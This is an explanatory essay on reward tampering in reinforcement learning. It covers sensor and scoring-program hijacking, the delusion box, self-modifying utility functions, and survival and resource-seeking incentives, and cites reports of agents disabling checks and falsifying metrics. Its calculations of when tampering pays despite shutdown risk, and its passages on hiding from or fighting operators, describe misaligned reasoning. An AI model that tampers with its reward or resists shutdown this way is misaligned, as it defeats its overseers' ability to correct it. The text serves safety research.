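# Reward Tampering from the Agent's Own Perspective: Success or Failure?

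## What reward tampering is and who judges whether it worked

Reward tampering is a failure mode of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. The reward might come from a program, a sensor or a person with a button. If the system's own actions can reach that source, interfering with it may be an easier way to raise the score than doing the task. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for clean floors could break into the computer that counts the points instead of scrubbing.

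The break-in is a failure by the designers' standard. Whether it is also a failure by the robot's own standard depends on what the robot's choices aim at, which could be the points, the floors, or something the points were supposed to indicate. An agent's "own standard" or "perspective" means only the criterion by which it ranks its options, and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

### Rewards, returns and utilities

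Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which acts, and an environment, which is everything it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a board position, and takes an action. It then receives a new observation and a reward, a number that scores how things are going. The reward function, usually a program or a trained model, computes that number from information about the situation. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot gets positive rewards for actions that bring it closer to the goal, such as placing the mug in a sink, and negative rewards for breaking the mug. It tries movements without being told which ones to make, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards those that scored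 well.

A single reward settles little, since a good move now may pay off much later. The usual yardstick is the return, the sum of rewards from the present onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts for 0.86 today, and one that is 17 steps away for 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Outcomes are uncertain, so the quantity to compare across policies is the expected value: multiply each possible return by its probability and add up the results.

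A utility function is whatever function an agent uses to rank possible futures, and it need not mention reward. Murphy points out that maximising the expected sum of rewards is one instance of the principle of maximum expected utility, the rule in decision theory that an agent should pick the option whose utility is highest on average. In this case, the utility of a future is the return it contains. Another agent could rank futures by the position on a chessboard, regardless of the rewards it receives. The two agents may behave identically as long as the reward process works as its designers intended, but tampering with that process makes the difference between them matter.

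The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, leaves no room for reward tampering. It consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward function that the agent cannot change. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, call this the secure feedback assumption, meaning that the reward the agent observes always matches the true one. The assumption is usually fair for an agent inside a simulated game. But an agent in the real world may be able to act on the hardware, programs and people that produce its reward.

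### Ways of tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define reward tampering as an agent inappropriately influencing its reward process. That process typically includes an implemented reward function and a mechanism that gathers data for it, and may include a way for users to update the function. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which it would receive if the process worked as its designers meant. Tampering weakens or breaks the link between the observed reward and the task.

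Reward-function tampering changes the rule that computes the reward. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set the score directly. Feedback tampering changes the rule through the people or data that train or update the reward function, so Everitt and colleagues class it as a form of reward-function tampering. They imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to design its own update, which installs a reward function that always returns the maximum.

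Input tampering falsifies the information the rule works on but leaves the rule itself intact. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stop driving. An extreme, imaginary case is the delusion box, a device that lets an agent write its own observations. For Everitt and colleagues, an agent tampers with its input when it pushes the relation between its observations and the facts that matter for the task outside the range of variation that the designers intended. This excludes ordinary changes to the observations, such as when a robot turns its head and its camera picks up something new. Holding a picture in front of the lens does count as tampering, even though the camera still records exactly what is in front of it.

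Older papers tend to call all of this wireheading, and they use the word loosely.

Tampering is one of two ways an agent can get more reward than its designers meant to give. The other is reward gaming, in which the agent leaves the reward process alone and exploits a badly written rule. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, classed both as reward hacking. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) repeats this classification, along with the split between function and input tampering. The stock example of gaming is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. Dharna and colleagues retell how an agent rewarded with that score found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong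 way round the track, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, with the scoring program working exactly as written throughout.

Kumar and colleagues distinguish gaming from tampering by which of two assumptions about feedback fails. Feedback is accurate if what the designer supplies reflects what the designer wants, and secure if it reaches the agent uncorrupted. Gaming exploits inaccurate feedback, while tampering exploits insecure feedback. In their example, an AI system manages an economy and is rewarded based on unemployment, inflation, output and similar indicators. The system is gaming if it sacrifices something important that the indicators leave out. It is tampering if it influences survey techniques so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment does not, even if the list of indicators is perfect.

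In practice, the boundary between gaming and tampering is not sharp. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched pairs of video clips of a robot claw and judged which clip came closer to the goal of grasping an object. The researchers inferred a reward function from those judgments. The agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Dharna and colleagues classify the case under exploited reward functions and warn that their categories overlap. One could just as well call it feedback tampering, since the claw's position misled the people whose judgments shaped the reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a kind of gaming that exploits the reward rule through a falsified input. The labels are therefore useful for identifying which part of the process failed, but less useful for sorting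 every case into a single category.

For a long time, most examples of reward tampering were hypothetical. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering, but that claim is now out of date. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites several studies in which AI agents cheated in their task environments by disabling assertions (checks that stop a program when something is wrong), leaking labels or falsifying intermediate metrics. The paper is about agents that improve themselves by rewriting their harness, the software that surrounds and runs a model. Tampering can accumulate in these agents because each round inherits the previous round's code, including any corrupted checks.

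### Why the numbers alone cannot show it

The definition depends on the word "inappropriate", which Everitt and colleagues explain for reward functions in terms of the designers' assumptions. The designers assume, explicitly or implicitly, that certain conditions will hold, and they hope that under those conditions the implemented reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually. The conditions typically include that the agent does not touch the function's source code or the feedback that trains it. The agent tampers when it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail.

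Their test case is a small grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The agent pushes the objects around, and at each step its observed reward is

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

where each Θ is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the grid starts with the signs the wrong way round. If the agent steps on the square where the user stands, both values change to the intended ones. Two further squares flip one sign each. An agent that does the best it can by observed reward makes both signs positive and then collects rocks and diamonds alike.

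Without the labels, the example is a grid in which stepping on certain squares changes the rewards for later states, as in many ordinary games. Everitt and colleagues conclude that nobody can determine from a standard Markov decision process alone whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. Someone has to add that these squares represent a reward function and that the agent is not supposed to bypass the user, because the same sequence of states, actions and rewards can count as tampering or as good play depending on how it is interpreted.

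### Three standards

The designers' intentions, then, determine what counts as tampering, but they don't determine whether it worked. That requires a separate standard for success, and there are at least three candidates: what the designers intended, the agent's standard when it chooses to tamper, and the agent's standard afterwards. The agent's two standards can differ because tampering may have replaced the first with the second.

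The grid shows how much the reward depends on which rule is used. Suppose the agent has made both signs positive and ends up with one diamond and two rocks in the goal area. The current rule gives a reward of 3 per step. The rule in place when the agent started would have given 1 for the same arrangement, and the intended rule would have given −1. Under the starting rule, two rocks and no diamond would have given 2, so by that rule the agent has ended up with less than it could have had, even though its observed reward has gone up.

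These figures are based on the assumption that the agent's standard is whichever reward function is installed, but it need not be. The agent's utility function might concern the reward signal itself, something for which the reward is only evidence, or some state of the world that its programmers never scored. In those cases, its standard may stay the same after tampering, since rewriting a scoring program does not automatically change the agent's goals.

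Whatever the standard, tampering succeeds if its expected utility, including its costs and risks, is higher than that of the best course without tampering, and it fails if its expected utility is lower. If the two are equal, an agent that judges by that standard is indifferent, so a trivial side benefit can decide whether it tampers.

An act of tampering does not reveal the agent's goal, because it may be a means to something other than reward. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. This agent makes the change as a kind of public pledge, not to get the reward that the new function produces.

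Tampering may also be a mistake. REALab, the simulated world that Kumar and colleagues built to study the problem, stores the agent's reward in the relative position of two blocks, which the agent can pick up and carry. An agent that is still exploring at random might simply bump into them. The researchers can measure the damage by comparing the value written to the blocks with the value read back. But even in this toy world, where every block position is recorded, the data don't show whether the agent meant to tamper. The researchers acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell "active" tampering from a failure to keep the mechanism in working order, and they recommend also comparing the agent's performance on the real task with that of a baseline agent.

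### The chess agent

A chess-playing agent illustrates these distinctions. The example comes from *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), where the agent gets a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Everitt and Hutter argue that this is enough to make a moderately intelligent agent try to win, but that a sufficiently intelligent one will realise it can modify its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward.

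In a slightly simpler version, the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. If the agent wins 60 per cent of its games by honest play (an illustrative figure), its expected reward from an honest game is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Over an endless run of games with a discount factor of 0.99 per game, honest play has an expected return of 0.6 / (1 − 0.99) = 60.

A referee watches the board and reports the result. A scoring program converts the report into a 1 or a 0, which reaches the agent through a reward sensor. Everitt and Hutter use a similar model, in which a chess judge issues an "inner reward" that depends on the true state of the board, and a function then converts this into the observed reward. Normally the function leaves the inner reward unchanged, but after the agent tampers with its sensor, the function returns 1 regardless of the inner reward.

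The agent has an incentive to tamper at each stage. For example, it could rewrite the scoring program to return 1 for every game, won or lost. This is reward-function tampering, and it replaces the rule that determines the reward for all later games.

It could instead seize the reward sensor and hold it at 1. The observed rewards would be the same as after the rewrite, and Kumar and colleagues treat corrupting a function and corrupting its output at every step as equivalent when the observed rewards are identical. Everitt and colleagues likewise count interference with the program's output as reward-function tampering. The two still differ in that seizing the sensor leaves the old scoring program unaltered, so anyone who ran it on a lost game would still get a 0. That could matter a great deal to an agent that judges success by the scoring rule rather than the reward signal.

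The third temptation is to bribe, threaten or deceive the referee so that losses are recorded as wins. This is input tampering, because the scoring program and the sensor work correctly but receive a false report. If the operators also use the referee's rulings to retrain the scoring program, it is feedback tampering as well.

Any of the three, if the agent carries it out undetected, raises the observed reward to 1 per game without helping the agent win at chess. An agent that keeps playing honestly still wins 60 per cent of its games, and one that stops trying wins fewer, so the intended reward stays at 0.6 or drops. The designers would clearly judge the tampering a failure. The agent's verdict is harder to determine, because it depends on which of these two rewards, if either, the agent is trying to raise. Everitt and Hutter compare the agent's choice to the one posed by Robert Nozick's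 experience machine, an imagined device that offers pleasant delusions to people who give up being of any use to the real world.

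## Agents whose goal is the reward signal

Suppose the chess agent's utility function is the reward it observes, with no reference to chess. Seizing the sensor then raises its utility from 0.6 to 1 per game. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, call such reward hijacking the correct way for a reward maximiser to behave. This does not settle when such an agent will tamper, or what it must do afterwards to benefit from it.

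### AIXI and the delusion box

Most of the formal work on these agents builds on AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement learner that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats its environment as an unknown computer program that takes in actions and outputs observations and rewards. It gives every possible program a starting weight that halves with each additional bit of length. As AIXI acts, it discards the programs whose output disagrees with what it has observed. It uses the rest to predict the results of each course of action, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

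No real computer can run AIXI. Hibbard explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that AIXI's search through programs can never finish, because no general method can tell which programs will eventually halt. Theorists use AIXI to model what a reinforcement learner would do with unlimited computing power.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe how ordinary learning could lead AIXI to tamper with its reward. One of the programs AIXI considers represents the hypothesis that reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If the reward does arrive that way, this hypothesis will probably come to dominate AIXI's predictions. If some sequence of actions would then give AIXI lasting control of the key, AIXI would find and carry out that sequence. According to the discussion site LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about AIXI's reward channel some years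 earlier.

Ring and Orseau (2011) formalized the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with a family of AIXI-style agents. Each agent has a utility function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to any history, the record of all actions and observations so far. A second function sets how much each future step counts. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected sum of weighted utilities. For the reward-seeking agent, every observation consists of a reward between 0 and 1 and other information, and the utility of a history is its latest reward. This agent weights all steps equally up to a fixed horizon and ignores later steps.

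The delusion box sits between the environment and the agent. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and also supplies a short program for the box. The environment produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace every reward with 1 and leave the rest of the observation alone. In the chess example, the agent would still see itself lose on the board but receive a reward of 1 for each loss. Ring and Orseau intend the box to represent any real shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers the reward.

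### When the agent uses the box

The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward per step it expects if the box exists and the agent doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau compare two values.

If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it gets 1 per step. If the box doesn't exist, it gets at least 0. The value of using the box is therefore at least

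P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P

If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets r when the box exists and at most 1 when it doesn't. The value of abstaining is therefore at most

P × r + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

Using the box is certain to be better once P > 1 − P(1 − r). Adding P(1 − r) to both sides gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1 / (2 − r)

For the chess agent, r = 0.6, so it uses the box if P exceeds 1/1.4, or about 0.71, and may use it at lower values of P. At P = 0.75, for example, using the box is worth at least 0.75 and abstaining is worth at most 0.70.

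The bound is conservative because it assumes that, if there is no box, a failed attempt to use it earns nothing while honest play earns a perfect 1. But the chess agent wins only 60 per cent of its honest games. If honest play is worth 0.6 whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt still earns nothing, the threshold falls to 0.6. If a failed attempt earns 0.3, the threshold is about 0.43. If it earns the same 0.6 as honest play, any probability above zero is enough. Under Ring and Orseau's assumptions, the agent must have switched by the time the probability reaches 0.71, but it could switch much earlier.

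The bound does not show that P will ever get that high. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be as confident as the argument requires. Even an agent modelled on AIXI may not explore that much. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with software that runs simplified relatives of AIXI in small grid worlds, includes an agent that begins almost certain that the squares next to it are traps. It would lose 5 points per step forever in a trap and loses only 1 by waiting, so it stays in its corner for the whole run and never finds out that there are no traps. An agent with a similar prior belief about the delusion box would never try it.

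In another demonstration in *AIXIjs*, nothing prevents the agent from tampering with its reward signal. One tile in the grid lets the agent modify its sensors so that every reward reads as the largest whole number the software can safely handle, about 10^16. The agent plans six steps ahead. It first explores normally, looking for the tile that dispenses the ordinary reward. When the sensor-modifying tile comes within six steps, the agent abandons the search and goes straight to it. The thesis describes this as almost by definition the most rational choice for an agent that wants to maximise reward. The grid was built to illustrate this point, so the demonstration confirms the logic but is not evidence about how easily an agent would find such a shortcut elsewhere.

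### Four agents, three of which use the box

Ring and Orseau gave three other agents access to the same box. These agents differ from the reward-seeking agent only in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which can happen only once, and 0 at all other times. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. The utility function uses only the observations to determine whether the agent has reached its goal, so the agent can program the box to produce observations that count as success. Suppose three fake observations would be enough, while reaching the goal for real would take ten actions. By Ring and Orseau's formula, the agent uses the box if P exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or 1/128.

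The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. In a complicated world its predictions keep failing, so once it believes the box exists, it programs the box to output something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the delusion box. It prefers histories it considered improbable, because an improbable observation rules out many hypotheses about the world. A box that runs the agent's own program can't teach it much beyond the fact that the box exists. Many possible worlds contain a delusion box, and to find out which of them it lives in, the agent has to let real observations through. Ring and Orseau conclude that the ideal version of this agent, which already knows how its environment works, will not consistently use the box, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.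 Of the four agents, they consider the knowledge-seeking one the best candidate for a generally intelligent machine. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objects that its utility function is very specialised, while designers need a way to prevent self-delusion in agents built for many other purposes.

The agents that use the box lose different amounts of information. The reward-seeking agent overwrites a single number and still receives everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the observations themselves, so they cannot observe the world while the box is running.

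For all three, tampering counts as success by their original standard, because that standard refers only to the observations they receive. Ring and Orseau write that such an agent, from its own perspective, "is just doing its job", although it probably fails at the task its designers had in mind. Tampering could count as failure for an agent whose utility depends on the state of the world.

### Keeping the signal high

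A single perfect reward is worth little to an agent that adds up rewards over a long future. With a discount factor of 0.99 per game, the chess agent's honest play is worth 60, and undisturbed tampering is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. But suppose that after each tampered game there is a probability q that the operators notice and switch the agent off for good, leaving it with a reward of 0 from then on. Tampering is then worth

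1 / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − q))

If q is 1 per cent, this comes to about 50, which is less than the value of honest play. If q is 0.1 per cent, it comes to about 91. Tampering breaks even at a risk of about 0.67 per cent per game, assuming that honest play carries no risk of shutdown. So tampering can be a failure even for an agent that cares only about the reward signal, if the agent is caught too soon.

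Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a simpler case of the same trade-off. One action always earns 1, and another earns 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the agent's interaction with its environment each time it is taken. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3.

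After the chess agent has fixed its reward at 1, it can't raise the reward for any single game. The only improvement left is to lower q, the chance of losing control of the signal. Ring and Orseau use this observation to argue that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival.

In this part of their paper, the agent's own program is stored inside the environment, which can read it and overwrite it. They define a survival agent whose utility is 1 at every step where its program is still the original one, and 0 otherwise. They then consider a reward-seeking agent under special conditions:

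- The only possible replacement for the agent's program is a "simpleton", which repeats one fixed action and makes the box output a reward of 0.
- The box can fake the reward while passing on all the other information, so the agent can still see what is happening around it.
- The agent already knows how its environment works and doesn't need to learn.
- The survival agent and the reward-seeking agent have the same horizon.

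While the original program is running, its best option is to set the box to 1, which makes the reward 1. After the simpleton takes over, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 at exactly the steps where the program is still intact, which is also when the survival agent gets its utility. The two agents have the same utilities and the same horizon, so they make the same choices.

Under these conditions the argument is sound. Ring and Orseau also conjecture that real reward-seeking agents would behave this way "under reasonable circumstances", and that learning agents would come to resemble the ideal one. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems, and Hibbard notes that the arguments about the delusion box are not complete proofs.

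The agents that blind themselves have a harder time dealing with threats. A prediction-seeking agent has to let in real observations to notice a threat, but those observations cause prediction errors, which lower its utility. A goal-seeking agent may first look for a safe place to use the box for as long as it needs. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could reach safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. If the real goal is easy and safe to reach, the agent may pursue that instead.

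### How far the survival argument holds

The reward-seeking agent values its survival only because the signal depends on it. In Ring and Orseau's special case, the simpleton that would replace the agent sets the reward to 0, so the agent has every reason to avoid replacement. But if the simpleton left the box set to 1, the reward would keep coming without the original agent. Orseau and Ring's companion work includes such an offer, which LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes as a very high reward in return for becoming unable to take any action except a default one. A utility maximiser accepts if the reward is higher than anything else it could get.

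The argument also works only if the agent faces a threat. In the first half of their paper, Ring and Orseau treat the agents as immortal, with nothing to lose by using the box. Once an immortal reward-seeking agent has permanently fixed its reward at 1, it has no reason to prefer one action over another, as long as neither disturbs the box. The agent in *AIXIjs* ends up in this state. After modifying its sensors, it loses interest in doing anything useful because "every action is bliss". It doesn't build defences, since nothing in its grid world can undo the change.

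Capping the reward does not remove the survival motive. Rewards in Ring and Orseau's model never exceed 1, but the agent still wants to collect as many of them as possible. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an essay for general readers, describes an agent that uses a camera to read its reward off a display. The agent can put a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It then tries to make sure that the camera sees a 1 forever, and it can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people who might interfere. The essay concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent would compete with humans for all the usable energy on Earth. Even a modest goal may not prevent this expansion. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, retells the case of an agent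 that wants only ten paperclips but still finds uses for more resources after it has apparently made them.

In the chess example, the gains from extra protection shrink quickly. Cutting the risk of shutdown from 1 in 10,000 per game to 1 in 100,000 raises the value of tampering from about 99.0 to 99.9, and no further precaution can raise it above 100. A tiny gain is still enough to motivate an agent that has no other use for its resources. But a fight with the operators could easily raise the chance of shutdown by more than the extra protection would lower it, in which case hiding or cooperating would serve the agent better. The conclusion that the agent would seize everything therefore also assumes that it would win such a fight.

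An AIXI-style agent might also become complacent. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that such an agent can never observe its own death, so it takes each danger it survives as evidence that it was safe all along. They prove that AIXI's estimated chance of dying on the path it follows tends to zero, even if the real danger persists. It may still believe that other actions, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. A tamperer that learned this way might keep avoiding dangerous actions it has never tried, but see less and less reason to add new defences.

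Where zero lies on the reward scale matters more than whether rewards are capped. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance of death and show that the agent treats death as an endless reward of 0. If rewards run from 0 to 1, nothing is worse than death. If all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment will choose certain death whenever it can. If the chess designers relabel a win as 0 and a loss as −1, successful tampering and being switched off both give the agent 0 for every game, so it has no reason to resist shutdown. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability is a chance of death and argue that it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance. The chess result holds under either interpretation, as long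 as shutdown counts as 0.

A short horizon weakens an agent's motive to survive but leaves its incentive to tamper. If the chess agent cares only about the current game, tampering gives it a reward of 1 instead of 0.6, and it loses nothing if the operators switch it off afterwards. It may even tamper more openly than a far-sighted agent, because it has no later rewards to protect. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter use a limited horizon in BoMAI, a theoretical variant of AIXI that maximises reward only within the current episode. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with an operator, and the episode ends when the operator leaves. By the time BoMAI could affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it cares about, so it gains nothing by seizing power there.

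### The rats and where the analogy fails

The name "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that electrical stimulation of certain parts of a rat's brain could act as a reward. At first the experimenter controlled the current with a button. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot where it had received its last shock. Later the rats controlled the current themselves with a pedal. They pressed it 200 times an hour or more when it delivered stimulation, compared with about 25 times in the first hour and no more than about five times an hour after that when it did nothing. According to *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of research on brain stimulation, rats will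 pursue such stimulation in preference to food and water.

As in the delusion box, the rat gains direct access to a signal that normally accompanies useful behaviour, and the useful behaviour stops. But the rat learned the value of the pedal by receiving stimulation, whereas the agent in *AIXIjs* headed for the tile before encountering its effect, because its model of the world predicted the reward. Recent stimulation also motivates a rat to seek more, which *Dopamine and Beyond* calls the priming effect. Ring and Orseau's agent lacks this effect and only compares expected future rewards.

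The biggest difference is what happens afterwards. Ring and Orseau compare their reward-seeking agent to a human drug user, except that the agent can still reason and receive information from the world. Michael Cohen and his colleagues draw the same contrast with a heroin addict in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*. A rat that ignores its food to keep pressing the pedal will eventually starve, which ends the stimulation, so a far-sighted agent that wanted the signal to continue would stop to eat.

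## Judging the future by present goals or by future ones

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent falsifies what it observes, but its utility function stays the same. A more capable agent might also be able to rewrite its utility function. It would then have to compare futures in which it has different goals, and it would need a rule for which goals to use in the comparison. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the agent's behavior depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future and which policy it expects its future self to follow.

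### A model of an agent that can change its goals

In this model, a percept consists of the observation and any reward that the agent receives at a step. As in Ring and Orseau's model, the utility function scores each step between 0 and 1 based on the history so far. The discount factor is γ. Everitt and colleagues add a second part to every action. Besides making an ordinary move in the world, such as a chess move, the agent selects the utility function it will have at the next step. To keep its goals unchanged, the agent selects the function it already has. In a parallel version of the model, the agent selects its next policy directly.

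The agent in this model is deliberately more powerful than a realistic one. It can make any change to itself at any step, without penalty, and it knows which of its actions will do so. If a safety result holds for an agent with this much freedom, it also holds for one with less. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a policy is a rule that maps whole histories to actions, and a learning program can keep following the same rule while its estimates of good moves improve. A Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock does modify itself, because the damage changes the rule it follows.

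The theorems also assume modification-independence, which means that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about future percepts may depend on the record of past modifications. The designers therefore can't build in a penalty for self-modification, and the environment responds to what the agent does but not to changes in its goals as such. In this setting, only the agent can modify itself.

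### Three ways to value the same future

Let h_t be the history up to and including step t, and u_t the utility function the agent has at step t. E stands for the expected value. Everitt and colleagues define three agents:

- The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have once that step is over. It maximises E[u_{t+1}(h_t) + γ·u_{t+2}(h_{t+1}) + γ²·u_{t+3}(h_{t+2}) + …]. In its forecast, the current policy chooses all the actions, although the main result is the same if later policies choose them.
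- The ignorant agent judges every step by its current utility function. It maximises E[u_t(h_t) + γ·u_t(h_{t+1}) + γ²·u_t(h_{t+2}) + …]. In its forecast, the current policy goes on choosing the actions, whatever the agent does to itself.
- The realistic agent maximises the same sum as the ignorant agent, but its forecast takes each future action from the policy that will actually be in place at that step.

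The hedonistic agent is a future-reward agent, which judges each future moment by the reward or utility it will register then, whatever function is in place. The other two are current-utility agents, which judge all futures by the function they have when they choose. "Hedonistic" is only a label for the formula. "Ignorant" is slightly misleading, because an agent with an accurate model of self-modification could in principle use the ignorant agent's formula, though designers typically build such an agent when they assume that its actions affect only the outside world.

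### The "return 1" command

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface by sending strings such as "Knight F3". A bug also lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1", which gives every history the highest possible score. This command changes the agent's own standard, unlike a rewrite of the scoring program, which is outside the agent.

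Suppose each game is one step and the agent wins 60 per cent of its honest games, as before, but the discount factor is now 0.9 per game (all figures are illustrative). Honest play is worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 to each of the three agents. After the command, every move looks equally good to the agent, so it stops trying and wins only 10 per cent of its games. The current game is unaffected, because the agent can choose a good move and a new utility function in the same action.

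The hedonistic agent uses the new function to score every game, starting with the current one. Sending the command is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with 6 for honest play, so the agent sends it regardless of how many games it will win afterwards.

The ignorant agent scores the future by wins and expects its present, careful policy to keep playing. It calculates a score of 6 with or without the command, so it has no preference. If it breaks the tie at random, it could send the command, which would be a serious mistake by its own standard, although its calculation does not show this.

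The realistic agent also counts wins, but it expects its careless successor to take over from the next game. The current game is worth 0.6. The successor's games are worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 when they begin, which is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 today. The total is 1.5, which is less than 6, so the agent refuses.

The realistic agent objects to "return 1" only if the command would make its successor win fewer games. If the successor won a share w of its games, sending the command would be worth 0.6 + 9w, which is less than 6 only when w is below 0.6. If the successor kept playing exactly as before out of habit, the agent would be indifferent. If some other new goal led to better chess and a win rate of 70 per cent, adopting it would be worth 6.9, so the agent would adopt it.

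### What the theorems prove

Theorem 14 shows that for a hedonistic agent, selecting "return 1" at every step is optimal after any history, whatever ordinary actions the agent combines it with. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and this policy scores 1 at every step, so its discounted sum reaches the maximum of 1 / (1 − γ). An agent that was certain to win every honest game would get 10 either way, so the incentive to modify is strict only when honest play would earn less than a perfect score.

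Everitt and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. The agent may come to care only about being able to keep receiving its new scores, like the survival agent in Ring and Orseau's argument, which would make it hard to stop. Or it may not care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which conditions lead to each outcome.

Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in the modification they make at one step, provided that its utility function, its beliefs and the available policies all disregard the record of past modifications. The agent predicts its future as if the new policy never takes control, so it expects the modification to have no effect on anything it values and could damage itself by accident.

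Theorem 16 covers the realistic agent. If the initial policy π_1 is optimal by the realistic formula with the initial utility function u_1, then for every later step t and every sequence of percepts,

Q_1(h, π_t(h)) = Q_1(h, π_1(h))

where h is the history so far, π_t is the policy the agent has by then, and Q_1(h, a) is the value of taking action a after h, as judged by u_1. In other words, however often the agent has rewritten itself, its current policy acts as well by the original standard as the original policy would have done.

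The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the current policy acts optimally by u_1 but chooses a successor that would act worse than π_1 after some possible percept. The agent's beliefs give every percept a probability above zero, so choosing this successor has a strictly lower expected value than choosing π_1. This contradicts the assumption that the current policy acts optimally. The successor must therefore be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to the successor it chooses.

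The guarantee holds only for histories that the agent can reach. The theorem does not rule out a successor that would play terribly in positions its own moves never lead to. Everitt and colleagues also concede that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because the agent maximises the same quantity they use to measure performance. The theorem also shows that performance stays good through any number of rewrites, without a special penalty for self-modification. Such a penalty would be hard to write, since it would have to allow useful changes such as faster code.

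### Earlier versions of the idea

The rule that the present goal should judge its own replacement is older than these theorems. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements, once it has found a formal proof that the rewrite is useful. In outline, it has to prove that

u(switch to the new code now) > u(leave the code as it is)

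The machine uses its current utility function to compare rewriting its code with leaving it as it is. Leaving it includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof that rewriting is better also shows that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber lets the machine change the utility function too, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. The machine therefore has to pass up any improvement whose value it can't prove.

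Omohundro (2007) made the argument without formal proofs in *The Basic AI Drives*. He reasoned that a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it, so almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He allowed that some exceptional systems would want to change theirs.

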